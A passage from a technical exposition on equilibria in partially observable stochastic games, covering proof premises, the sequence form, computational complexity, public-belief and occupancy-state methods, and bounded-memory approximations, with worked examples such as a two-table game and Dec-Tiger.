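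In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) follow the route through Nash and Kuhn for games in which agents can create other agents, with a cap on the population to keep the game finite. They also try to show that the strategies can be chosen to form an equilibrium in every *subgame*, a part of the tree that begins at a single node which the players can identify. Their proof treats the start of every stage as such a node, but this can fail when observations are private. In the two-table game where only player 1 knows the table, player 2 cannot tell at the second stage whether play is at a node for table A or one for table B, so no subgame begins there. The existence of a Nash equilibrium does not depend on this step.

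### Where the proof uses each premise

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Finitely many actions and observations, finite horizon | Counting the plans |
| Finitely many states | Writing each payoff as a finite sum |
| Known model | Filling in the table |
| Finitely many players | Brouwer's theorem |
| Expected payoffs | Nash's argument that some strategy in use is no better than average |
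| Perfect recall | Converting mixed into behavioural strategies |

The number of states matters least because states enter the table only through averages, which still exist with infinitely many states if the rewards are bounded. But having infinitely many actions can rule out an equilibrium, as in the game of naming large numbers.

A game with infinitely many players may also have no Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player says 0 or 1. A player who says 0 gets a payoff of 0, and a player who says 1 gets a payoff of 1 if only finitely many players say 1, and −1 otherwise. No single player's choice affects whether that number is finite. If the players randomise independently, the probability that infinitely many of them say 1 is either 0 or 1, by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. If it is 0, every player prefers to say 1, so infinitely many do. If it is 1, every player prefers to say 0, so nobody says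 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

The proof does not require a commonly known model. If the players disagreed about the initial distribution $b_0$, each could compute their own entries in the table from their own probabilities, and every later step would still work, though a zero-sum game might stop being zero-sum. Every cell must still contain one definite number per player, so a player who knows only that the probabilities lie in some set also needs a rule for choosing from that set.

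The equilibrium also depends on $b_0$, and a single strategy may not be best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove this with a three-state example in which an adversary may misreport some states to the agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, always choosing action 1 guarantees 0 from state 1 and 100 from state 3, while choosing between the two actions with equal probability guarantees 50 from either state. A strategy that is best from both states would therefore need at least 50 from state 1 and 100 from state 3. To get more than 0 from state 1, it must sometimes choose action 2 after repeated reports of state 1. But the adversary can send the same reports when the true state is 3, where action 2 yields 0, so the strategy gets less than 100 from state 3.

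Expected payoffs matter because they are linear in a player's own lottery, and without this linearity an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose that each player in matching pennies dislikes randomising and loses $4cp(1-p)$ from their payoff for showing heads with probability $p$, where $c$ is a small positive number, so that the loss is $c$ for a fair coin and 0 for a definite choice. Each player's payoff is then strictly convex in their own probability, so a best response is always a definite choice. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite choices, so the modified game has no equilibrium.

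The guessing game lacks perfect recall. It has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so the proof works up to the conversion to behavioral strategies and fails there. Checking deviations requires only the weaker condition that no player faces the same decision point twice. According to *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, nearly all of game theory and its applications assume perfect recall, partly because equilibria may not exist without it.

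### Why not apply the fixed-point argument to behavioural strategies?

A behavioural strategy is a list of lotteries, and the set of such lists is also closed, bounded and convex. Looking for a fixed point in this set would avoid the enormous table, but the usual argument requires each player's payoff to be *quasi-concave* in their own strategy, meaning that an average of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two. Payoffs in a game with several stages can violate this even if the players have perfect recall.

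The guessing game showed this for a player 1 who forgets the first choice, and it remains true if player 1 remembers it. If player 2 guesses by tossing a fair coin, "L at every history" and "R at every history" each earn ½, but their average, a fair coin toss at every history, earns only ¼. The average earns less because the payoff multiplies the probability of the first choice by that of the second. As Kaplowitz and colleagues note, the payoff is a polynomial in the behavioural probabilities, and it is not jointly linear in them.

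A second shortcut is to treat each private history as a separate player with the original player's rewards. Nash's theorem then applies, but in the resulting equilibrium a player may still gain by changing the lotteries at several histories at once, even with perfect memory. Suppose a player chooses L or R twice, and LL pays 1, RR pays 3 and anything else pays 0. If the player always chooses L, even after R, no change at a single history raises the reward, but switching to R at both steps raises it from 1 to 3.

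### The equilibrium of the two-table game

When only player 1 knows the table and both players see the actions, player 1 can guarantee a total of ¾. An equilibrium also requires a strategy for player 2 that keeps player 1 from getting more than ¾. The following pair of strategies meets both conditions.

- Player 1 tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom at stage 1, whatever the table, then plays Top at table A and Bottom at table B.
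- Player 2 tosses a fair coin between Left and Right at stage 1. At stage 2 player 2 plays Left with probability ¼ after Top and with probability ¾ after Bottom.

Player 2 cannot gain by deviating, because player 1's first row reveals nothing and player 2 loses an average of ¼ at stage 1 and ½ at stage 2 with either column.

To check player 1's deviations, it is enough to consider each first-stage row at each table, because at the second stage it is optimal for player 1 to pick the only row that can give a positive payoff.

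| Table | First row | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| A | Bottom | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | Top | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | Bottom | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Every row of the table gives ¾, so no strategy of player 1 earns more. The pair is a saddle point and the value is ¾.

As in matching pennies, player 2 is indifferent between the columns at equilibrium but must still mix in the right proportions. If player 2 played Left with probability ½ after Top and still played it with probability ¾ after Bottom, player 1 could play Top twice at table A for a total of ½ + ½ = 1. The best total at table B would still be ¾, so player 1's average over the two tables would rise to 7/8.

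Player 2 has other optimal strategies. Player 2 can play Left with any probability $a$ between 0 and ½ after Top, provided that the probability of Left after Bottom is $a+\tfrac12$. With $a=0$, for instance, player 1 gets ½ at table A and 1 at table B, which again averages ¾.

### Many equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoff, and combining player 1's strategy from one equilibrium with player 2's from another also gives an equilibrium. The players therefore do not need to have the same equilibrium in mind. Other games generally lack these properties.

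Suppose two players each choose radio channel 1 or 2. If both choose channel 1, their payoffs are 2 and 1. If both choose channel 2, their payoffs are 1 and 2. Otherwise both get 0. Each matching choice is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, player 1 picks channel 1 with probability 2/3 and player 2 picks it with probability 1/3, and each player's expected payoff is only 2/3. If player 1 follows the first equilibrium and player 2 the second, they choose different channels and both get 0. When the game lasts two stages, the players can use any of the three equilibria at each stage, so there are at least nine equilibria.

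In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give each agent a required probability of reaching a goal, and point out that a game may have equilibria but none that meets these requirements. In the channel example, one of the three equilibria gives player 1 at least 1.5, but none gives both players that much.

When all agents share a payoff, existence can be proved without a fixed-point theorem, because the best pure profile is an equilibrium. There may also be worse equilibria. In single-stage Dec-Tiger, the team gets −2 if both agents listen and ½ × 20 − ½ × 50 = −15 on average if both open the left door. If one agent switched to the right door, the team would get −100. If one switched to listening, the team would get −46 on average, since the standard rewards when one agent opens a door and the other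 listens are 9 for the treasure and −101 for the tiger. So both opening the left door is an equilibrium, although it is 13 units worse than both listening.

Even when all the agents want the best profile, several profiles may tie for best. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that a central planner who issues joint actions can pick any of them, but agents who act separately must all pick the same one. He argues that the difficulty for such teams is selecting an equilibrium, since the best payoff is well defined.

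### The size of the table

The proof gives a way to find an equilibrium by writing down the game's payoff table, solving it and converting the solution. Hespanha and Prandini call this method constructive but severely limited, because the table is so large.

Suppose a player has two actions and receives one of two observations after each stage, with no observation before the first. If histories record both actions and observations, the player has 1 possible history at stage 1, 4 at stage 2 and 16 at stage 3. A three-stage game gives the player 21 histories and $2^{21}$ pure strategies, about two million. A four-stage game gives 85 histories and $2^{85}$ pure strategies, about $4\times10^{25}$.

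Much of this is duplication, because a pure strategy and the observations together determine the player's own actions. If we count only sequences of observations, three stages give $1+2+4=7$ histories and $2^7=128$ strategies, and four stages give $2^{15}=32{,}768$ strategies. For two such players, the payoff table has 16,384 cells with three stages, about a billion with four and about $5\times10^{18}$ with five. If the players also receive an informative observation before the first action, as in Hespanha and Prandini's model, three stages give $2^{42}$ strategies, or $2^{14}$ if histories leave out the player's own actions.

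The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of histories. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, therefore describe the conversion as doubly exponential.

An equilibrium in mixed strategies can involve a huge number of pure strategies. In one of their examples, player 1 picks a string of $k$ bits, one per stage, and player 2 tries to guess each bit in turn. Player 2 wins only by matching the whole string. The only optimal lottery over strings gives each the same probability, so for $k=20$ it mixes over more than a million strings. The equivalent behavioural strategy is a fair coin toss at each of the twenty stages.

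One way to avoid the full table is the *double oracle* algorithm. It starts with a few strategies for each player, solves the small table they form, adds each player's best response to the solution, and repeats. Versions of it have needed only tens or hundreds of rounds in very large games, but Zhang and Sandholm show that it can be extremely slow. In their counterexample the players pick $k$-bit numbers, again bit by bit. The player with the larger number wins 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly 1. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the largest number, but the best response is never more than one above the largest number found so far. The algorithm therefore raises that number by at most one per round, and from a random start it takes a number of rounds proportional to $2^k$ on average.

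### The sequence form

For game trees with perfect recall there is a much smaller description, the *sequence form*, which Bernhard von Stengel developed in the 1990s. It uses the weights from the proof of Kuhn's theorem directly. For each private history $h$ and action $a$, let $x(h,a)$ be the product of player $i$'s own action probabilities along $h$ and then at $a$. The list of all these weights is a *realization plan*. A list of non-negative numbers is a realization plan exactly when

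$$\sum_{a}x(h,a)=x(h^-,a^-)\quad\text{for every }h,$$

where $h^-$ and $a^-$ are the player's previous history and action, and the right-hand side is 1 if $h$ is a first history. Dividing $x(h,a)$ by $x(h^-,a^-)$ recovers the behavioural strategy wherever the divisor is positive.

Player $i$'s choices affect a path's probability only through one of these weights. The payoff is therefore linear in a player's own realization plan when the other players' plans are fixed, as *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) points out. This linearity repairs the failed shortcut. In the guessing game, averaging the realization plans for "always L" and "always R" gives a plan that makes the first choice by coin toss and then repeats it, which still earns ½. The set of realization plans is closed, bounded and convex, so one can prove existence by applying a fixed-point theorem to it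 directly, without listing pure strategies.

The sequence form has one weight for each pair of history and action, plus one for the empty sequence, so the number of weights is linear in the size of the tree. In the two-table game where only player 1 knows the table, player 1 has 10 private histories and player 2 has 5. They have 1,024 and 32 pure strategies, which give a payoff matrix with 32,768 cells, while the sequence form has 21 weights for player 1 and 11 for player 2. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026) uses the sequence form to analyse a pitcher against a batter.

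For two-player zero-sum games, the sequence form leads to a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Let $y(k,b)$ be the weights of player 2, and let $U(h,a;k,b)$ be the stage reward when the players choose $a$ at $h$ and $b$ at $k$, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves that lead there and summed over the hidden states. Give each history $k$ of player 2 an unknown $v_k$. If player 2 has a single first history $k_0$, player 1 maximises $v_{k_0}$ over realization plans $x$ subject to

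$$v_k\le\sum_{h,a}x(h,a)\,U(h,a;k,b)+\sum_{k'}v_{k'}\qquad\text{for every }k\text{ and }b,$$

where $k'$ runs over the histories that can follow $k$ and $b$. The inequalities make $v_k$ the least that player 2 can hold the rest of the payoff to, weighted by the probability that chance and player 1 allow $k$ to arise.

In the two-table game this program has 25 unknowns. At player 1's equilibrium strategy, each of player 2's four second-stage histories has $v_k=\tfrac14$, since either column adds ½ × ½ to player 2's expected loss. Two of these histories can follow each first column, so $v_{k_0}=\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac34$, the value found before.

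A two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its tree, because it can be written as a linear program, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extends this result to a stricter kind of equilibrium. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014) describes software that applies the sequence form to games drawn on screen. Garrido-Merchán reports that when the two players' payoffs do not sum to zero, the equilibrium conditions become a *linear complementarity problem*, in which at least one unknown in each of certain pairs must be zero. The standard method, Lemke's algorithm, does not run in polynomial time.

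### How hard are finite-horizon POSGs?

An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree may not be polynomial in the size of the tuple, because the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. Complexity theorists measure running time against the size of the tuple and usually assume that the horizon is no larger than that size. They study yes-or-no questions, such as whether a team can earn at least $K$. Asking whether an equilibrium exists would be pointless, because the answer is always yes.

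For one player, the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable within that limit.

Deciding whether some joint strategy achieves at least a given expected payoff is harder for a team. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, for two or more agents with a common payoff, this problem is complete for NEXP if the horizon is smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time given the right hint, which here is a joint strategy. Since NEXP is provably larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem for all teams.

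The proof of hardness uses a tiling puzzle, which is to decide whether an $n\times n$ board can be covered with given types of tile, subject to rules about which may lie side by side. The input gives $n$ in binary, so the board is exponentially larger than the input. In the game, each of two agents learns the coordinates of one square, bit by bit, and then names a tile for it. The team loses if the agents name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that do not fit together on neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of winning only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole board. A winning strategy therefore exists exactly when such a tiling does. The result holds even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the state.

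In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) added an opposing team and asked whether the first team has deterministic strategies that give each member a positive payoff whatever the second team does. With at least two agents on each side, this problem is complete for NEXP$^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time with access to a solver for NP problems. In their game, the first team must tile a board so that the second team cannot tile another board whose first row is the first board's last row.

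The construction needs two agents per team because a single agent would learn both squares and could name matching tiles without having a tiling. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open the cases in which one side has a single player. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, obtained the same complexity class for teams of any size by requiring the first team to get a positive payoff only when the second team also expects one. The first team then need not guard against opponents who would hurt themselves to harm it.

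The sequence form gives a better bound for two opposing players who may randomise. The tree is exponentially large, and the linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Deciding whether player 1 can guarantee $K$ therefore takes at most exponential time, so the problem is in EXP.

| Who plays | Complexity of "can they secure $K$?" |
|---|---|
| One player | PSPACE-complete |
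| Two opposing players, randomised strategies | between PSPACE and EXP |
| A team without an opponent | NEXP-complete |
| Two opposing teams of at least two, deterministic strategies | NEXP$^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete |

If EXP and NEXP differ, as most theorists believe, finding an optimal joint policy for two cooperating agents is harder than solving a zero-sum game between them. This is because each player in the zero-sum game has perfect recall, so the sequence form applies, whereas a team acts like a single player with imperfect recall.

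The exact complexity of the duel seems to be unknown. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) settles a special case in which the opponent makes a real choice only in the first round, when it picks the model the agent will face. Polynomial memory is enough in that case, as it is for an ordinary POMDP. The paper describes the case where the opponent acts in every round as still open.

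## Equilibria based on summaries of the history

A Dec-Tiger agent can have about 60 million private histories after ten stages, and a strategy has to specify what to do at each. In a POMDP, the player can discard the history and keep only the belief about the state. With several players, that belief is not enough, because each player must also predict what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen and done.

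### What a belief about the state leaves out

In the two-table game in which only player 1 knows the table and both players see the actions, player 1 is certain of the state throughout at table A. In the equilibrium found earlier, though, player 1 expects ¼ from the second stage after opening with Top and ¾ after opening with Bottom, because player 2 plays Left with probability ¼ after Top and ¾ after Bottom. Player 1's belief about the state is the same in both cases, so player 1 also needs to remember the opening row.

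Player 2 has a different difficulty. If player 1 opens with the paying row with probability $x$, player 2's belief in table A after seeing Top is $x$. Player 2 therefore needs to know player 1's strategy, which nobody observes, to update the belief, while the caregiver in the crying baby problem needed only the numbers in the model.

If both players have private information, player 1 has to consider what player 2 believes, what player 2 thinks player 1 believes, and so on. Once everyone's strategies are fixed, the others' private histories determine their lotteries over actions, so player $i$ needs only a joint belief over the hidden state and those histories, instead of this infinite regress. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of stages, and the belief changes whenever the others' strategies change.

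### Summaries that keep an equilibrium

Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, give a general condition under which players can replace their private histories with shorter summaries that they update after every stage. The summaries are *mutually sufficient* if, for each player $i$, whenever the other players rely on their own summaries, $i$'s current summary is as good as the full history for predicting the reward and $i$'s next summary after each action. Player $i$ then faces an MDP whose state is the summary, and has a best response that depends only on that summary.

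Tang and colleagues prove that a finite game with mutually sufficient summaries has an equilibrium in which everyone uses only the summaries. No player can gain from deviating, even to a strategy that uses the full history. The proof considers the best actions at each summary, assuming optimal play afterwards. Every lottery over those actions is also optimal, which gives the convexity that a fixed-point theorem needs. The proof cannot rely on Kuhn's theorem, because a player who keeps only a summary may lack perfect recall.

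Restricting players to such summaries can still eliminate some equilibria. In an example from the same paper, player 1 takes 0 or 1 from player 2. Player 2 sees this and then decides whether player 1 gains 1 or loses 1, which doesn't affect player 2's own payoff. If player 2 ignores what player 1 took, player 1 takes 1. If player 2 rewards taking 0 and punishes taking 1, player 1 takes 0 and gets 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 1 − 1 = 0. Both are equilibria, but player 2 can carry out the second only by remembering what player 1 took. Similarly, in a stochastic game where everyone sees the state and the actions, the current state is a mutually sufficient summary, but players who remember only the state cannot punish past actions.

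A stronger condition, *unilateral sufficiency*, preserves every equilibrium payoff. The summary must be good enough whatever strategies the others use, and the information the player drops must reveal nothing more about those strategies. The player can then replace the dropped information by randomising privately. For example, if several firms have private costs that evolve independently given everyone's public prices, each firm can forget its past costs and keep only its current cost and the public record.

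### The common-information method

Players' histories often overlap. Nayyar, Gupta, Langbort and Başar use this overlap in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*. They split each player's history into a public part $c_t$, which everyone has, and a private part $p_{i,t}$. They replace player $i$ with a *virtual player* who sees only $c_t$ and chooses a *prescription* $\phi_i$, a rule that gives an action, or a lottery over actions, for each possible $p_{i,t}$. Player $i$ then applies $\phi_i$ to $p_{i,t}$. In the two-table game, virtual player 1 doesn't know the table but can prescribe "Top at A, Bottom at B".

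A strategy that depends on $c_t$ and $p_{i,t}$ amounts to choosing a prescription for each $c_t$, so the two games have the same equilibria. The virtual players, however, all have the same information. They can therefore try to use a single *public belief*,

$$\pi_t(s,p_1,p_2)=\Pr(s_t=s,\;p_{1,t}=p_1,\;p_{2,t}=p_2\mid c_t),$$

as the state of their game. When new public information $z_{t+1}$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives

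$$\pi_{t+1}=F(\pi_t,\phi_1,\phi_2,z_{t+1}).$$

The prescriptions appear in the formula because a public action can reveal private information, and how much it reveals depends on the prescription that produced it. But the virtual players do not see one another's prescriptions. The method therefore requires *strategy-independent beliefs*, meaning that all strategies that can lead to a given public history must give the same public belief. The formula then no longer depends on the prescriptions.

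Under this condition, every finite game has an equilibrium in which each player's lottery depends only on their private information and the public belief. The theorem also assumes that public information only accumulates, and that each player's private information changes only through their own actions and observations. One finds the equilibrium by working backwards from the last stage. For each possible public belief at that stage, one solves a one-stage game in which the players' private information serves as their types, then adds the resulting payoffs to the rewards of the stage before and repeats the process. By Nash's theorem, each one-stage game has an equilibrium in lotteries.

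The condition holds if the players share all observations and actions with a one-stage delay, but it can fail with longer delays. It also holds if all information is public, or if actions affect neither the state nor what anyone learns. In the two-table game, it holds if player 2 learns the table after the first stage, but it fails if player 2 sees only the actions, because the belief after Top is then $x$.

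The paper works through a two-stage example in which each player chooses 0 or 1 and wants to keep their own costs low. The state is 0 or 1, with equal probability at the start. Player 1 sees it, player 2 sees it correctly with probability 2/3, and everything becomes public one stage later. The costs are as follows, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, player 1 chooses 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
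| State 0, player 1 chooses 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State 1, player 1 chooses 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| State 1, player 1 chooses 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the players choose different numbers, the next state is 1 with probability 3/5. If they choose the same number, that probability is 3/4 from state 0 and 1/2 from state 1.

The last stage has an equilibrium in which both players choose 1, whatever they see. Player 2's cost is then 0, and player 1's expected cost is the probability that the state is 1. Adding these costs to those of the first stage gives a one-stage game, which has an equilibrium in which each player chooses the opposite of what they see. If player 1 sees 0, for example, the expected total cost is 0.7 for choosing 1 and 0.98 for choosing 0. If player 1 sees 1, it is 0.87 for choosing 0 and 0.90 for choosing 1. The expected total costs in this equilibrium are 47/60 for player 1 and 1/3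 for player 2.

In this example, there are only three possible public beliefs at each later stage, however long the game lasts. In general, there may be as many public beliefs as public histories, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon. This is still far smaller than the table of pure strategies, which grows doubly exponentially.

If the beliefs depend on the strategies, virtual player 1 can compute the public belief only by assuming a prescription for virtual player 2. If player 2 secretly deviates from it, player 1 continues with a wrong belief, and player 2 may gain by tracking both the correct belief and player 1's. Player 2's best response can then depend on more than one public belief, so the argument for existence fails.

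In a team, no member gains from deviating secretly. The members can agree on their prescriptions in advance, so each can compute the public belief. A single coordinator can then replace the virtual players and solve a one-player problem whose state is the public belief. The method therefore finds the best strategies for teams without the condition on beliefs.

### A game with no belief-based equilibrium

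Tang and colleagues show that equilibria based on the public belief can fail to exist when the beliefs depend on the strategies. In their zero-sum game, player 1 sees the result of a fair coin toss and either keeps the coin as it is or turns it over. Player 2 sees whether player 1 turned the coin, but not the coin itself, and then chooses Up or Down. Player 1 gets 2 if the coin ends up heads and player 2 chose Up, 1 if it ends up tails and player 2 chose Down, and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus of $c = 1/6$ for keeping the coin.

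The game has exactly one equilibrium. Player 1 makes the coin end up heads with probability 1/3, whichever side it showed at first. Player 2 therefore believes that it shows heads with probability 1/3, both after a keep and after a turn, and expects to lose 2/3 with either choice. But player 2 must choose Up with probability 1/6 after a keep and 1/2 after a turn, which makes player 1 indifferent:

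| Coin at first | Keep | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/6 + 2 × 1/6 = 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Tails | 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

A strategy based on beliefs would have to use the same probability $q$ of Up in both cases, because the belief is the same. Player 1 would then be indifferent at heads only if $3q=5/6$ and at tails only if $3q=7/6$, and no single $q$ satisfies both. The game's only equilibrium is therefore not belief-based. Ouyang and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that belief-based equilibria always exist, but Tang and co-authors refuted this with an example that predates this one.

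The same thing happens in the two-table game if only player 1 knows the table. In every equilibrium, player 2's belief is ½ after either row, but player 2 must play Left with a probability exactly ½ higher after Bottom than after Top. The public belief therefore does not determine which lottery player 2 must use to remove player 1's incentive to open differently. Tang and colleagues describe finding summaries that depend on the players' strategies and still guarantee an equilibrium as an open problem.

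### Occupancy states

For zero-sum games there is a summary that always gives the right value, although the players generally cannot observe it during play. Delage and colleagues use the *occupancy state* $\eta_t(h_1,h_2)$, the probability that the players have the private histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ at stage $t$, given how both have played so far. Let $\beta_i$ be player $i$'s *decision rule* for stage $t$, which assigns a lottery over actions to each private history. The next occupancy state is

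$$\eta_{t+1}\big((h_1,a_1,o_1),(h_2,a_2,o_2)\big)=\eta_t(h_1,h_2)\,\beta_1(a_1\mid h_1)\,\beta_2(a_2\mid h_2)\sum_{s,s'}b(s\mid h_1,h_2)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o\mid a,s'),$$

where $b(s\mid h_1,h_2)$ is the probability of state $s$ given both histories. The two decision rules thus determine the next occupancy state with certainty, as well as the expected reward $r(\eta_t,\beta_1,\beta_2)$. As Garrido-Merchán notes for teams, the state has absorbed all the randomness. The POSG becomes a deterministic game whose states are probability distributions and whose actions are decision rules.

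To compute the occupancy state, a player would need to know the opponent's past decision rules. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) therefore uses it only in an algorithm that plans before play begins. The occupancy state reduces to the state itself in games where every player sees the state, and to a belief about the state in games where all actions and observations are public. Bovy and colleagues apply the same construction to robust POMDPs.

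Suppose that in the first stage of the two-table game, player 1 plays the paying row with probability $x$ and player 2 chooses a column by coin toss. Of the eight combinations of table, row and column, the four with the paying row have probability $x/4$ each and the other four have $(1-x)/4$ each. From this occupancy state, the second stage is worth $\min(x,1-x)$, because player 2 picks the column that gives 0 at the likelier table. Adding the $x/2$ from the first stage gives the same totals as before, with a maximum of ¾ at $x=\tfrac12$.

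In general, Delage and colleagues prove that the value satisfies

$$V_t(\eta)=\max_{\beta_1}\min_{\beta_2}\Big[r(\eta,\beta_1,\beta_2)+\gamma\,V_{t+1}\big(T(\eta,\beta_1,\beta_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the update above and $V_{H+1}=0$. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) gives a proof by induction on the number of remaining stages.

### Exchanging max and min at each stage

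In the equation, player 1 chooses first at every stage, but the order does not matter because the expression in brackets is concave in $\beta_1$ and convex in $\beta_2$.

To see why, fix $\beta_2$ and let $\beta_1$ vary. The probability $m(h_1')$ of each next history $h_1'$ of player 1 is linear in $\beta_1$. The conditional probability of player 2's history given $h_1'$ does not depend on $\beta_1$ at all, because the factor $\beta_1(a_1\mid h_1)$ cancels. Now fix a strategy for player 2 from the next stage on. Player 1's best response earns some amount $\nu(h_1')$ from each history, and these amounts do not depend on $\beta_1$ either. The value is therefore

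$$V_{t+1}=\min\sum_{h_1'}m(h_1')\,\nu(h_1'),$$

where the minimum is over player 2's future strategies. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so $V_{t+1}$ is concave in $\beta_1$. The same argument with the players swapped shows that it is convex in $\beta_2$. The expected reward is linear in each rule, the sets of rules are closed, bounded and convex, and everything is continuous. Maurice Sion's generalisation of the minimax theorem, published in 1958, then gives max min = min max at every stage.

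This exchange concerns values. If each player solves the stages separately and combines the solutions, the result need not be an equilibrium. Delage and colleagues illustrate this with a two-stage version of matching pennies, in which player 2 chooses second without seeing player 1's choice. If player 1 tosses a coin, every reply by player 2 has an expected payoff of 0, so "always heads" is optimal from that occupancy state. But if player 1 also always shows heads, player 2 loses 1 every time. Player 2's second-stage rule must therefore also be good against the other choices player 1 could have made at the first stage.

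The coin game had the same gap between values and strategies. At a belief of 1/3 in heads, the second stage is worth min(2 × 1/3, 2/3) = 2/3. Player 1 keeps the coin half the time, which adds ½ × 1/6 = 1/12, for a total of ¾. The public belief is enough to compute the value of the game, but not player 2's equilibrium strategy.

### An algorithm

Delage and colleagues base an algorithm on the recursion by adapting *heuristic search value iteration*, a method for POMDPs. The algorithm stores an upper and a lower bound on $V_t$. In each round it generates a path of occupancy states from the initial one, with each player choosing the rule that is best under the bound more favourable to them. It then goes back along the path and tightens both bounds.

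To avoid the matching pennies problem, the algorithm stores complete strategies. Each piece of the upper bound comes with a strategy for player 2 for the rest of the game and, for each private history of player 1, a limit on what player 1 can gain against that strategy. The lower bound has the same structure with the players' roles reversed. Linear programs combine the stored strategies into lotteries. Once the two bounds at the start of the game differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the stored strategies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

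There are infinitely many occupancy states, so the algorithm must infer the value at one state from the value at nearby ones. With no discounting, $h$ stages left and stage rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the value changes by at most

$$\tfrac12\,h\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

times the total change in the probabilities. The two-table game attains this limit. Changing $x$ by 0.1 near 0.6 changes the eight probabilities by a total of 0.2 and the value of the second stage by 0.1. Finitely many small regions therefore cover all the occupancy states closely enough, and the algorithm always stops.

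It may take extremely long, though, because the number of regions grows very quickly with the horizon. Each decision rule must also cover every private history at its stage. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) identifies this very large space of decisions as the main obstacle to using occupancy states.

### Remembering only recent events

If the state changes a lot by chance, old observations matter little, and players lose little by remembering only the last few stages. Sang and Maheshwari prove this for games with infinitely many stages. In their truncated game, the state is the public information from the last $\ell$ stages, and each virtual player's prescription depends only on the private information from those stages. An arbitrary fixed distribution replaces the belief at the start of those stages. The truncated game is a discounted stochastic game with finitely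 many states and actions, so it has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem.

Sang and Maheshwari assume strategy-independent beliefs and three kinds of forgetting. Using the window instead of the full history must change the public belief by at most $f(\ell)$, the distribution of new public information by at most $g(\ell)$, and player $i$'s belief about the state and the others' private information by at most $f_i(\ell)$. All three must shrink to zero as $\ell$ grows. If no reward exceeds $\bar r$ in size and the discount factor is $\gamma$, an equilibrium of the truncated game is then an equilibrium of the original game up to

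$$\varepsilon(\ell)=\frac{2\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(4f(\ell)+4\gamma\,g(\ell)+\max_i f_i(\ell)\Big).$$

In their example, one player controls a hidden global state, and everyone sees that player's actions and a noisy public signal of the state. The other players also have private local states, which are redrawn at random at every stage. The forgetting errors are $f(\ell)=f_i(\ell)=\alpha^\ell$ and $g(\ell)=0$, where $\alpha$ is the product of two numbers, one measuring how strongly the global state affects the next one and the other how informative the signal is. With two global states, suppose the signal is right with probability 2/3 and the current state shifts the probabilities of the next one by at most ¼. Then $\alpha=\tfrac14\times2=\tfrac12$. For $\bar r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, total payoffs can reach 10 and the bound on the error is $1000/2^\ell$. The error is therefore at most about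 1 with a window of ten stages and less than 0.001 with a window of twenty.

The truncated game is finite but can still be very large. With two possible private observations per stage, a window of twenty stages has about a million possible contents, and every prescription must specify what to do for each of them.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, replace the condition on beliefs with other restrictions on the game. Each player has a local state that only they observe and only their own actions affect, so players learn nothing about one another from their observations. The players interact only through their rewards. The game must also be a *potential game*, meaning that whenever one player alone changes their state or action, a single function shared by all players changes by exactly as much as that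 player's reward. Teams with a common reward are a special case.

Their forgetting assumption, *filter stability*, is that after each new action and observation, the distance between any two beliefs shrinks by a factor of at most $1-\rho$. With $H$ stages and rewards between 0 and 1, an equilibrium among strategies that use only the last $m$ observations is then an equilibrium of the full game up to

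$$8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

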